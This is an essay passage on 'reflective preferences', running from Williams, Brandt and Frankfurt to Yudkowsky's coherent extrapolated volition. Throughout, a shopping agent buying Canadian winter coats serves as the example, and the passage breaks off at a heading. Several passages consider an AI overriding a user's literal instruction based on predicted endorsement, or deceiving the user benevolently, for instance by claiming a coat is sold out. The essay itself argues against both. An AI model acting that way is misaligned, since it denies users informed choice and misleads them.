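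P is one particular person. David Lewis proposed a more general schema in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), on which values are the things we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis then had to say who "we" are. For a shopping agent, only the user's response matters, so two neighbours who would choose different coats after the same amount of thought are not in conflict.

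"Would want" can cover anything from eager approval to not minding. After an hour's thought, a user might tolerate A, B or C but want only B. An agent that counts toleration as endorsement can easily claim that users endorse whatever it does.

Most of the disagreement concerns I, the *idealisation*, or the set of improvements that the agent imagines in the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists several proposals, including full information, vivid awareness of everything relevant, faultless reasoning from the motives one already has, and ideal virtue. These could lead to very different purchases. A perfectly virtuous version of the user might buy coat D and give the $230 difference between C and D to a food bank, which is admirable but has little to do with the instruction. The reflective preference is just what the user wants now if I contains almost nothing,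 but too many improvements would have the agent shopping for a different person.

The schema's last words, "for P as P actually is", matter because an improved person has different needs from the actual one. Peter Railton, whose account in "Moral Realism" (1986) the schema mostly follows, notes that a fully informed person would want no more information but might still want their less informed self to have some. Similarly, an improved user who already knew how each coat felt in a January wind would not need a returns policy. The actual user might need one, so the improved user would want the agent to choose a shop that takes coats back.

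### Correcting the facts

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams thinks it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he does. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, but his desire for gin doesn't, so a friend who knew the truth would take the bottle away and look for some gin.

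Now suppose the Toronto user picks coat A because they want to protect sewing jobs in Canada and assume that a Canadian brand sews its coats there. Wanting coat A is like wanting what is in the bottle, and wanting to protect jobs is like wanting gin. If the user learned that coat A comes from Vietnam, they would no longer want it but would still want to protect jobs, and coat B is the cheapest one that serves that aim. Narrative Research's shoppers similarly switched to "Product of Canada" after learning what the labels meant.

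It is less clear how many facts the agent should add. Williams allows that people can have reasons they don't know about, but thinks the relevance of the missing fact must be fairly close and immediate. If the Winnipeg factory will shut unless it sells 200 more coats this winter, that is probably close enough. It would be a stretch to say the user has a reason to avoid coat C because the owner's pension fund holds shares in an American airline, even if the user would care once told. Railton sets no such limit. His improved person has complete and vivid knowledge of their own body, mind, history and surroundings, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. It is hard to see how anyone could check what such a person would want in a coat. Williams's standard is vaguer, but an agent could at least try to apply it.

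### Thinking for longer and more consistently

A user could know everything relevant about the four coats and still not know which one they want. Williams describes several ways in which deliberation can help. People can satisfy two desires one after the other, or decide which of two conflicting desires matters more. When they want something only in general terms, such as an entertaining evening, they can work out what would count as getting it. The Toronto user similarly has to work out what would count as "supporting Canada".

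Williams points out that imagination can also create or remove a desire, by giving someone a more concrete sense of what fulfilling it would involve. A user who pictured the sewing room in Winnipeg might start to care about it.

However, Williams insists that deliberation has to start from motives the person already has. In his example from Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of clear thinking would lead him from what he cares about to enlisting. His family say there is a reason for him to join, and Williams finds it very plausible that claims like this are false. By this standard, the benefits of coat B in Winnipeg give the user a reason to buy it only if thinking properly about something they already care about would lead them to buy it.

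Richard Brandt described a more demanding procedure, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and when it bears on what they want. Nobody steers them with praise, blame or rewards. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process. He expected some desires to fade, including aversions people picked up from their parents without any experience of their own, and cravings that early deprivation had made too strong.

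Brandt's test might apply to the user who was poor for years and still buys the cheapest coat. Each time they flinched at a price above $200, they would picture their current bank balance and the morning the lining of their last cheap coat tore. If the flinch faded, the agent would have grounds for looking beyond D. If it persisted, it would count as rational even if nobody could defend it, because the test depends only on what happens to the desire.

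Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) added a demand for consistency. As Smith (2024) recalls in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, the book treated desires for things for their own sake as open to criticism if they were not suitably general or did not belong to a maximally coherent and unified set. For example, a user might pay extra to protect sewing jobs in Winnipeg but not baking jobs in Hamilton. This standard would push them towards caring about Canadian jobs in general, but they could remove the inconsistency equally well by caring about neither. Smith now thinks the book gave the wrong account of what makes such desires open to criticism. He also notes that people can want very different things without apparent incoherence. The book's answer was that everyone who escaped criticism would have to converge on the same desires, but other philosophers dispute this.

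### Wanting to have the desire

Someone can know the facts, think the matter through and still wish they wanted something else. Harry Frankfurt argued in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that a capacity of this kind distinguishes persons from other creatures. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move you to act.

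Frankfurt distinguishes second-order desires from second-order volitions with the case of a doctor who treats addicts. The doctor wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug, and so has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. An unwilling addict has a second-order volition, because he wants not to act on his craving even though he takes the drug. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton addict may have conflicting desires but does not care which of them he acts on.

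Lewis proposed that to value something is to have a second-order desire, the desire to desire it. An addict can therefore desire a drug without valuing it. The ideal conditions for valuing something, he thought, are those in which one imagines it as fully as possible.

The shopper who always buys the cheapest coat and regrets it resembles the unwilling addict. They know that D is Chinese and have thought about this often enough. They told the agent to "buy Canadian" because they want their desire to support Canada to override their desire to save money. An agent guided by higher-order endorsement would therefore rule out D. Another shopper might feel torn between the same two desires but have no view about which should prevail. That shopper is a wanton about coats, so the agent will learn nothing by asking what they want to want.

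It isn't obvious that higher-order desires should override lower-order ones. The Pomona notes ask whether someone might be freer acting on the desires they wish they didn't have. A user who grew up ashamed of spending money on themselves might long for C and wish they could be content with D, and more thought might remove the shame rather than the desire for C. The notes also ask why anyone should stop at the second order. The user could have a third-order desire to stop wishing they were content with D.

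Each kind of improvement can change the choice of coat, even for a single user. In this example they are added one after another.

| Improvement | Coat the user wants | Why |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | They want to protect sewing jobs and assume a Canadian brand sews its coats in Canada |
| Correct facts | B | It is the cheapest coat sewn in Canada |
| Longer thought | C | They realise they also want to keep money from American firms, and $110 more than B is only $22 a year over five years |
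| Higher-order endorsement | B | They would rather not let anger at American firms guide them, but still want to protect jobs |

This user would want both B and C "on reflection", so the phrase means little until somebody specifies which improvements to the user it assumes. Dorsey, a philosopher who defends an unusual form of idealisation, argues that both its critics and its defenders have overlooked how different its roles can be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky combines all three improvements in his term "extrapolated volition", which means what people would decide if they knew more, thought longer and were more as they wish to be.

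### Copying the improved self or taking their advice

An agent that has imagined an improved version of the user could buy either the coat that person would buy or the coat that person would advise the actual user to have. Railton chose advice. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated without realizing it and that milk would make this worse. He also knows that clear liquids would soon help, even with the homesickness, but that Lonnie would find them distasteful. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he had to take Lonnie's place, with Lonnie's stomach and tastes, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would like to drink himself. He suggests that the answer might well be clear liquids.

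Smith sharpens the contrast with the example of a squash player, which he adapts from Gary Watson and which Tubert (2016) discusses in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. After a humiliating defeat, the player is furious and wants to hit her opponent with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player walked over, she would be unable to resist hitting her opponent. Her rational self, knowing this, would want her to leave the court and calm down. On the *example model*, the player has reason to do what her rational self would do. On the *advice model*, which Smith prefers, she has reason to do what her rational self would want her to do in her actual state.

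The two models can lead an agent to buy different coats. Suppose the user worries about money far more than their bank balance justifies. Their improved self no longer has this worry and would happily pay $420 for coat C. The actual user would see the charge, sleep badly for a week, return C and angrily order D. An agent that copied the improved self would buy C. But the improved self would probably advise the actual user to buy B, which protects the sewing jobs at a price the user can accept.

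Delegation changes which weaknesses an adviser has to plan around. The squash player has to walk across the court herself, but a shopper with an agent doesn't have to make the purchase herself. If the user's only weakness is a habit of grabbing the cheapest coat, the agent can ignore that habit and order C, because the user won't be there to grab anything. The agent still has to plan around weaknesses that appear after the coat arrives.

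An adviser can't treat everything about the user as fixed, however. If the mistaken desire for coat A were fixed, the adviser would have nothing to correct. Tubert proposes holding fixed only what the person is capable of and their *unmotivated* desires, which don't depend on other desires. If someone wants to take the number 5 bus because they think it goes to the beach, that desire should disappear when they learn that the bus goes elsewhere. But if they simply woke up wanting to be at the beach, the adviser has to work with that desire. Likewise, the adviser can discard a desire for coat A that depends on wanting to protect jobs, but has to keep a plain fondness for Canadian things. An agent that followed Tubert would therefore need to know whether the user wants Canadian goods for their own sake or as a means to something else.

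Brandt would not have protected unmotivated desires in this way. The user's reluctance to pay more than $200 may not depend on any other desire, but cognitive psychotherapy could still remove it. Tubert's rule keeps the agent closer to the user's current desires, but it also preserves any that come from poverty or upbringing. For a coat, preserving them seems the safer error, since the user can buy a better one later.

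Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, defends the example model. He argues that it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that a theory built on advice no longer ties a person's reasons to what could motivate them, since good advice can leave its recipient unmoved. Tubert replies that advice must stay close to the person's motivation when the adviser has to work with that person's actual desires and abilities. A shopping agent makes Johnson's worry more practical, because it can carry out advice that the user would never have taken. It is a further question whether a predicted endorsement gives the agent the authority to do so.

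### The argument for serving reflective preferences

A definition of reflective preference doesn't show that a helper should act on one. The main argument that it should goes roughly as follows:

1. People give instructions for reasons.
2. Some of those reasons rest on mistakes.
3. A helper should serve the reasons that remain once the mistakes are gone, even if the instruction's wording points elsewhere.
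4. Reflection reveals those reasons.
5. So a helper should do what the person would endorse on reflection.

Premise 1 is mostly true, but people sometimes have a reason to want their instructions followed literally. Someone who has joined a boycott may want to keep to it without exception so that they don't have to decide again in every shop. An agent that made an exception because it inferred a deeper aim behind their instruction would defeat the purpose of the rule.

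The label survey supports premise 2 when the mistakes are factual. It is harder to show that a user who cares about seamstresses but not bakers has made a mistake, or that a user who wishes they were less angry is mistaken to be angry. The argument therefore supports correcting factual mistakes more strongly than the other two improvements.

Premise 3 gets most of its appeal from cases like Williams's. A decent barman wouldn't pour petrol just because the customer had pointed at the bottle. But he would also tell the customer that it was petrol, which is quick and lets the customer decide what to drink instead. The example therefore supports telling people about their mistakes at least as strongly as it supports acting on what they would want if they weren't mistaken. Justifying acting without telling them requires cases where telling them is impractical, such as a hundred small grocery decisions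 a week, and buying a $310 coat is probably not such a case.

Premise 4 is the weakest, because "reveals" implies that the reasons already existed. The man at the bar wanted gin all along, but the Toronto user's aims may be partly unsettled, like those of Hart's rule-maker, and deliberation can create new desires. When it does, the improved user's choice can't be the reason the actual user gave the instruction. A helper might still do well to follow that choice, but the argument would then need the further premise that a decision someone would make has a claim on a helper similar to that of a decision they have made.

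### Why correct the wants at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a more basic difficulty. *Subjectivists* about well-being hold that things are good for people because people want them. Most add that only improved wants count, since actual wants often lead people astray. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Enoch asks what entitles subjectivists to correct wants. If wanting something makes it good, it is unclear how a want could be mistaken.

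He compares this with checking the time. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery, because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. But if the correct time were whatever the watch showed, cleaning or charging it would not make it more accurate. So if improving people's wants is like repairing a watch, something must be good for them independently of what they want, and subjectivism is false.

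Enoch considers other defences, including that idealised wants may match our considered views about what is good for people. He replies that many possible theories could do that, so a theory needs more in its favour than getting the right answers. Another defence is that people do try to learn more and imagine their options more fully before they decide. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that they believe, rightly or wrongly, in a good that they are trying to discover. He concedes that his argument is weaker against subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many prominent subjectivists do.

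Sobel replies that information makes a want more truly a want for its object. Someone who wants an option they have misunderstood wants it, in a sense, only as they falsely imagine it to be. He compares the idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can do this without any idea which flavour ought to win. The fact they are trying to get right is what each flavour is like to eat, and the person's liking still settles which is best for them.

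This is a good answer for factual mistakes. The user who wanted coat A as a coat sewn in Canada wanted a coat that doesn't exist, so the agent can correct them without any theory about which coats are good for people. Sobel also has a fair response to the charge that subjectivists choose their idealisation to get the results they want. He argues that anyone trying to rig the answer would be unlikely to pick a procedure whose results are so hard to know. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

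Sobel's reply supports accurate information and vivid imagination, which are part of what Brandt asked for, but an agent might want to idealise further. The reply doesn't explain why a user's desires should be more consistent, or why the desires they wish they had should count for more than the ones they have. Even accurate information has limits. Sobel had argued in earlier work that nobody could perfectly forecast all their possible first kisses, because someone who had experienced several could no longer experience one as a person who had never kissed anyone. Owning a coat is easier to forecast, but a user who has never owned a $420 coat may not know what it is like to worry about leaving it on a train.

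A more modest approach, which Sobel attributes to Donald Hubin, gives authority to what people actually want for its own sake, not to what they would want hypothetically, and uses information only to find the means. On this approach, the man should have gin because he wants gin, and the agent buys B because the user wants to protect jobs. This covers many of the corrections a shopping agent would make, but it doesn't help a user whose basic wants conflict. Enoch would also ask why those wants should count when the user's other actual wants do not.

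Enoch's watch raises an awkward choice for an agent. If the agent treats a user's reflection as evidence about what is good for them, better evidence, such as a doctor's opinion or a study of what makes people happy, might override even the improved user's wishes. The agent would then be pursuing what Gabriel calls the user's interests. If the agent instead serves the user's wants because they are the user's, it needs to justify each improvement in a way the user would recognise. Connie Rosati's proposal, which Sobel discusses, may offer such a justification. It relies on what people would want under conditions that they themselves, when sober and aware, accept as authoritative. An agent could apply this by asking users which kinds of correction they want it to make. The Toronto user might welcome corrections about labels but tell it to leave their anger at American firms alone.

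## How extrapolated volition departs from what the user asked

The idea that people should control how a system corrects them also appears in AI theory. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI system should act on people's extrapolated volition, counting only the desires they would want it to count. The essay is mainly about what such a system should do for all of humanity, but it begins with an example involving one man and two boxes.

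Fred wants a diamond, which is in either box A or box B. He guesses A and asks for it, but his helper knows that the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants B, even though he has decided on A. He gives four reasons to think that handing over A would not help Fred:

1. Fred would be disappointed when he opened A, and happier if he opened B.
2. Fred would predictably look back and wish he had chosen B, whereas he would be satisfied with having chosen B.
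3. Fred wanted the box containing the diamond, and chose A only because he guessed that it was that box.
4. Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

These reasons lead to the same conclusion about Fred but can lead to different conclusions about a shopper. Suppose the Toronto user orders coat A, assuming that a Canadian brand sews its coats in Canada, and never reads the label. They wear it for five years without disappointment or regret. But the coat wasn't made in Canada, as they wanted, and they would have chosen differently if they had known. A company that judged its agent by returns and star ratings would count this order as a success.

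Yudkowsky lists several ways the helper could respond, including advising Fred to ask for B, opening the boxes to let him look, and simply handing him B. The helper could also destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make his mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. Yudkowsky doesn't pick one. His example shows that there is a problem with giving Fred what he asked for, but it doesn't show that the helper should hand him B without telling him. Opening the boxes takes a few seconds and lets Fred decide for himself, like telling Williams's drinker about the petrol.

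Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew what was there. This is a riskier guess than the one about Fred. Only B contains the diamond, so Fred's aim determines the choice, but the friend may have wanted either a cold drink or something to mix with vodka. A shopping agent has the same difficulty when no coat meets the user's conditions and it has to guess their second choice.

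### Spread, muddle and distance

Nobody can read a person's volition directly, so a helper needs a procedure to infer it. Yudkowsky warns that a procedure doesn't extrapolate volition just because someone calls it "volition-extrapolating". For example, someone could give that name to imagining Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpreting its waving leaves. Yudkowsky doesn't supply a working procedure, but he offers three measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how far to trust an extrapolation.

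*Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know or compute today. If the Toronto user thought for an hour, they might choose coat B six times in ten and coat C four times in ten, depending on whether they first pictured the sewing room in Winnipeg or its American owner.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. A muddled person wouldn't want the banana if they got it, but would complain if they didn't. A muddled shopper would return C because it cost $420 and return D because it was Chinese. Learning more about the user might reduce the spread, but it wouldn't resolve the muddle, since the agent already knows the user will be annoyed either way.

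Arbital discusses a related case, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which the person picks, or work out which they would enjoy most. A very capable helper could predict what the person would ask for on learning that their preferences were circular. Or the helper could let them choose their own toppings and only make sure that the pizza wasn't poisonous. A shopping agent can already take the first approach by showing the user all four coats side by side.

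*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps towards it are. Yudkowsky treats the person's actual decision as the starting point and distinguishes three grades:

| Distance | How the present person would respond |
|---|---|
| Short | They would readily agree once somebody explained it |
| Medium | They would need extended education and argument, after which it would seem obvious |
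| Long | They would find it incomprehensible, and not just outrageous or annoying |

A misleading label creates a short-distance case. Suppose a user who wants to protect Canadian sewing jobs asks by name for coat A, which has a maple leaf and the words "Designed in Canada" on its tag. Learning that the coat was made in Vietnam would probably be enough to make them switch to coat B. Few people would object to the agent taking this into account, though it could also tell the user where coat A was made.

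In a medium-distance case, a user would stop wanting to buy Canadian if they took a course in the economics of trade. They would learn that the extra $120 for coat B is money they can't spend elsewhere, perhaps at a restaurant down the road, and hear that protecting less productive industries keeps workers out of more productive ones. By the end of the term, it might seem obvious to them that coat D was the better buy, even for someone who cares about Canadian workers. An agent that acted on this prediction would respond to "buy Canadian when you can" by ordering a Chinese coat for a user who had not taken the course.

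The prediction also depends on who teaches the course. Another lecturer might spend more time on garment workers who never find comparable jobs, or on boycotts as a bargaining tool in a trade dispute. The online article *normative extrapolated volition* distinguishes valid arguments from arguments that merely change our minds, using conditions we would endorse to tell them apart. Its extreme example of the latter is a rotating spiral pattern that effectively hacks the brain. A persuasive lecture that leaves out the best objections is harder to classify. Even if the agent considered only fair courses, they might lead the user to different coats, a problem that philosophers have raised for idealisation in general.

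Some medium-distance cases depend more on self-knowledge than on argument. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder isn't part of Fred's volition and calls this a medium-distance judgement. He suspects that people would call it short-distance if they could routinely modify their own minds, because Fred's regret would then seem as ordinary as his regret at opening the wrong box.

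Long-distance cases are hard to illustrate because any example readers can understand is too close to what they already know. Advice to avoid certain aerosol cans because they damage the ozone layer would have been sound, but a shopper in 1800 lacked almost every concept needed to understand it. Similarly, if an AI predicted that a vastly wiser version of the Toronto user would insist on coat A, for reasons nobody alive could follow, the user would have no way to tell the prediction from a malfunction.

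### Why "stop" should count for more than "do this"

Yudkowsky proposed that distance, spread and muddle should weaken the case for making something happen more than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't comprehend. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Ruling out one narrow possibility takes less influence over the future than steering towards one, and a mistaken veto tends to leave many options open.

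On this view, the agent should give little weight to the economics course, because "buy D" is a specific instruction that contradicts the one the user gave. It should give more weight to a prediction that the user would bitterly regret spending $420 on C, at least enough to delay the order and ask.

However, a veto becomes more like an instruction when there are few options. An agent that rules out one coat in a thousand leaves the user plenty of choice, but one that rules out three of four has chosen the fourth. Buying nothing also has consequences if it is January in Toronto and the user has no coat. Asking the user avoids both problems, provided they reply soon enough.

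Yudkowsky left the original passage in his essay but almost immediately added that he no longer thought this rule necessarily belonged in the AI's initial design. He wanted humanity to be able to rewrite that design, and worried that rules demanding wide agreement for big changes would entrench the programmers' first attempt. That worry is reasonable for a system that shapes everybody's future. But a shopping agent that is slow to depart from its instructions entrenches only what its user said, which the user can change with a new instruction. The rule may therefore suit a shopping agent better than the system he had in mind.

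He also held that when there is too much spread and muddle, an early AI of this kind should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely, rather than guess. A shopping agent would usually only need to ask its user, but it must first notice that the answer is missing.

Language models often answer as if a user's stated preferences settled a question when they don't. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sets of preferences and asked questions that the preferences did not always answer. Accuracy was much lower on the unanswerable questions, and close to zero in several settings. Some questions gave a ranking of single items and asked the model to compare bundles of them. Suppose a user ranks Canadian sewing first, Canadian ownership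 second and a low price third. Coat B has the first feature and coat A has the other two, so the ranking doesn't settle which coat the user prefers. On questions like this, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained one item and the other bundle contained 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks, but on one it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even when it had enough information. The study used abstract rankings, and newer models have come out, so the error rates may not carry over to today's shopping agents. Still, a developer who wants an agent to ask when it is unsure can't assume that telling it to do so is enough.

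### The exemption for powerful AI

Yudkowsky is much stricter about human helpers. He thinks they should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily agree with. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. This is partly because people are too unreliable at this kind of extrapolation, and partly because they have a strong evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He notes that society recognises exceptions, such as parents and children.

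Yudkowsky exempts a powerful AI from this limit and explains why with a story about a genie. Fred makes a dangerous wish, and the genie tries to explain the danger. Fred tells it to stop its insolent backtalk and follow orders, so the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred by giving him such a genie and shooting him.

The example has some force. In the essay, Fred becomes a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and a warning he can't understand hardly gives him an informed choice. A sufficiently capable AI might also predict people far better than their friends can, without any evolved urge to meddle. But the example supports refusing a wish more strongly than granting a different one. A genie could save Fred's life by doing nothing, without working out what a wiser Fred would have wished for and giving him that.

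A shopping agent has a weaker claim to the exemption. A bad coat doesn't threaten the user's life, and the user can normally understand the relevant facts and return the coat. The agent's predictions may also be unreliable, as the bundle questions suggest. The agent has no evolved tendency to meddle, but the company behind it may have a commercial reason to, as in Riedl and Desai's example of a company that had a deal with a seller.

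Yudkowsky's essay also sets a stricter test than the genie story, which is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. By that standard, an AI has to earn trust through its performance, and an agent that guesses wrong about coats hasn't done so. Yudkowsky's two reasons for restraining friends concern bad predictions and bad motives. Someone could also think that Fred's disagreement settles the matter because it is Fred's life, and that reason would apply even to a perfect predictor.

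Following extrapolated volition can also conflict with honesty. *Position* (2026), which also aims to look beyond revealed preferences, objects that an AI guided by humanity's extrapolated volition would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. The paper would rule this out whatever the volition turned out to be. Quietly moving Fred's diamond into box A is a small deception of this kind, since Fred leaves believing he guessed correctly. A shopping agent might falsely tell its user that coat D had sold out, because the user would be glad, on reflection, not to have been tempted. A fixed rule against lying would prevent that without anyone having to work out what the user would endorse.

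### The version for all of humanity

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies extrapolation to all of humanity together. The AI would work out what people would want if they had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agreed. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so Yudkowsky allows a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity to counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where the wishes don't converge, the AI should leave options open.

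Arbital again uses pizza to illustrate this. Nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, a standard example of the destruction an AI could cause by pursuing a worthless goal, but still disagree about toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Winter coats are presumably like toppings, so the collective version would not determine which of the four to buy.

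Yudkowsky decided against giving each person their own extrapolated wish because he thought a system built on individual wishes could never switch to collective decisions. Any mistake in the rules for how those wishes interact would therefore be permanent. Starting with the collective choice was meant to be more cautious because a collective system could later hand decisions over to individuals. However, it lets a majority affect people who object.

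Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for a far more capable system than a shopping agent. The system would need to model people well enough to predict how they would change, and to control outcomes that affect everyone. Arbital describes CEV as too difficult a target even for the first smarter-than-human AI, and recommends starting with a system that performs limited tasks. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, treats CEV as a precursor concerned with a superintelligence that shapes the future, whereas its own subject is many actors pursuing many different goals. It also doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint. For a shopping agent with one user, the useful parts of Yudkowsky's essay are its distinctions about Fred.

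### One-step hypotheticals

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed staying much closer to a person's present views by using *one-step hypotheticals*. A one-step hypothetical is a brief imagined intervention, such as a question from a friend or an email, that makes someone picture a situation and judge it. The AI estimates how the person would respond to a huge range of these within a short period, perhaps a week. It treats each one as the first in that period, so that earlier ones don't influence the answer.

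Armstrong writes this as a function *f* that maps each hypothetical *h* to a pair (*M*, *J*), where *M* is the mental model that *h* brings to mind and *J* is the judgement the person makes within it. Let *S* be "my extra $120 supports a sewing room in Winnipeg" and *S′* be "I keep the $120". If *J*(*S*, *S′*) is positive, the user prefers to support the sewing room, and a larger number means a stronger preference. Nobody could ask a real person every question, so the AI has to estimate *f* from what it knows about that person.

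This method can handle the "Designed in Canada" tag, because a short message can mention Vietnam. It deliberately excludes the economics course. Armstrong even restricts a general wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing, since that would let the course back in. The method uses what people would think when they first meet a problem, without making them any smarter, and he described it as a first tentative step towards CEV.

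Relying on a user's first reactions keeps the interpretation close to the user, but those reactions can conflict. A user might say yes to "Would you pay $120 more to support a sewing room in Winnipeg?" and no to "Would you give $310 to an American company?", although both questions describe buying coat B. Armstrong expected such contradictions and planned to weight the answers and combine them. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a user who thought for longer might have resolved the conflict themselves. His method also corrects factual mistakes without removing bad values. If a user avoids a country's products because they despise its people, the resulting preferences will still reflect that.

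### Which version of the user to start from

Both approaches start from a person at a particular time, so they are awkward to apply to a standing instruction. A user who said "buy Canadian" in February may have different values by November, when they need a coat.

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) examines this difficulty for personalised AI advisers meant to help people live by their own values. The proposed adviser models both the user as they are and the person they aspire to be, then gives advice meant to narrow the gap. The *anchoring problem* arises when the user's values seem to change. The adviser can "drop anchor" and preserve the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to the user's current values or aspirations. An adviser that anchors too firmly ignores real changes in the user's values, but one that always adjusts lets the user excuse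 every lapse as a change of values.

Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a host. The adviser points to the user's wish to be vegetarian again, and the user replies that this doesn't describe them. Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser's model of the user may have been wrong, the user may have changed, or the user may still hold the value but deny it through weakness of will or lack of self-knowledge. "I never cared about that" suggests the model was wrong, and "I no longer care about that" suggests the user changed, but someone making excuses could say either.

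The same puzzle arises if the shopper who gave the instruction because they regretted always buying the cheapest coat now says "just get D". Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser might ask what has changed and how the user felt about its earlier advice. It would expect a fuller explanation for a sudden, dramatic change than for a small one with an obvious cause. By default it would support the values the user has endorsed after deliberation, but those values can be mistaken. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, and his considered judgement is what needs correcting.

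Co-reasoning suits an adviser better than an agent. An adviser that isn't convinced its user has changed can leave its model of the user as it was, and the user can still eat the meat. A shopping agent that isn't convinced might buy a different coat or refuse to place the order. It could avoid this by treating the purchase and the standing instruction separately. It could remind the user why they gave the instruction, ask whether they still want D, and order it if they say yes, but keep the instruction for later purchases until the user cancels it. One question seems reasonable for a coat, but a user who had to defend their values before every small purchase would soon go back to shopping without the agent.

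## Whether reflection leads to a single answer

A user can answer when an agent asks "do you still want D?", but an agent that predicts what an improved version of the user would say has to assume there is an answer to predict. Suppose an idealisation requires certain facts and a certain amount of thought. The user could meet those requirements by many *paths*, hearing the facts in different orders, in different words or from different people. Let *R*(*p*) be the coat the user wants at the end of path *p*. The approach works if *R*(*p*) is the same coat on every path, or if the coats are so alike that the difference hardly matters. If half the paths end at coat B and half at coat C, there is no single "coat the user would want on reflection", however good the agent is at predicting. Yudkowsky's "spread" partly measures this problem.

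### The order of the facts

Suppose the Toronto user is about to learn that buying B or C supports factory jobs in Canada, and that much of a coat's carbon footprint comes from making the cloth. Coat C's cloth comes from a Canadian mill that runs on hydroelectric power, while coat B's is imported from a mill that burns coal. If the user hears about the jobs first, they might settle on B, the cheapest coat that protects those jobs, and treat the coal as a drawback of a good purchase. If they hear about the emissions first, they might settle on C and count the jobs as another point in its favour. Either way, the user ends up knowing the same facts and believing nothing false, but the two coats differ in price by $110.

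Someone who carefully reconsiders a question may still be influenced by the order in which they considered the cases. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested something close to this in "Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection" (2015). They gave professional philosophers and other academics moral puzzles, including versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one death. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgements as much as the other academics'. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The order effect was no smaller in that group, or among people who said they were experts on that specific issue.

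A person can't consider the same cases in two different orders with a fresh memory each time, so experiments like this compare groups. If researchers assign people to the groups at random and the groups answer differently, some of those people would have answered differently in the other order. The result suggests that a pause and some expertise are not enough to remove the effect. It doesn't show that order would still matter after a month's thought, because the delay in this experiment was short and trolley cases are harder than questions about coats.

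### One judge for several lives

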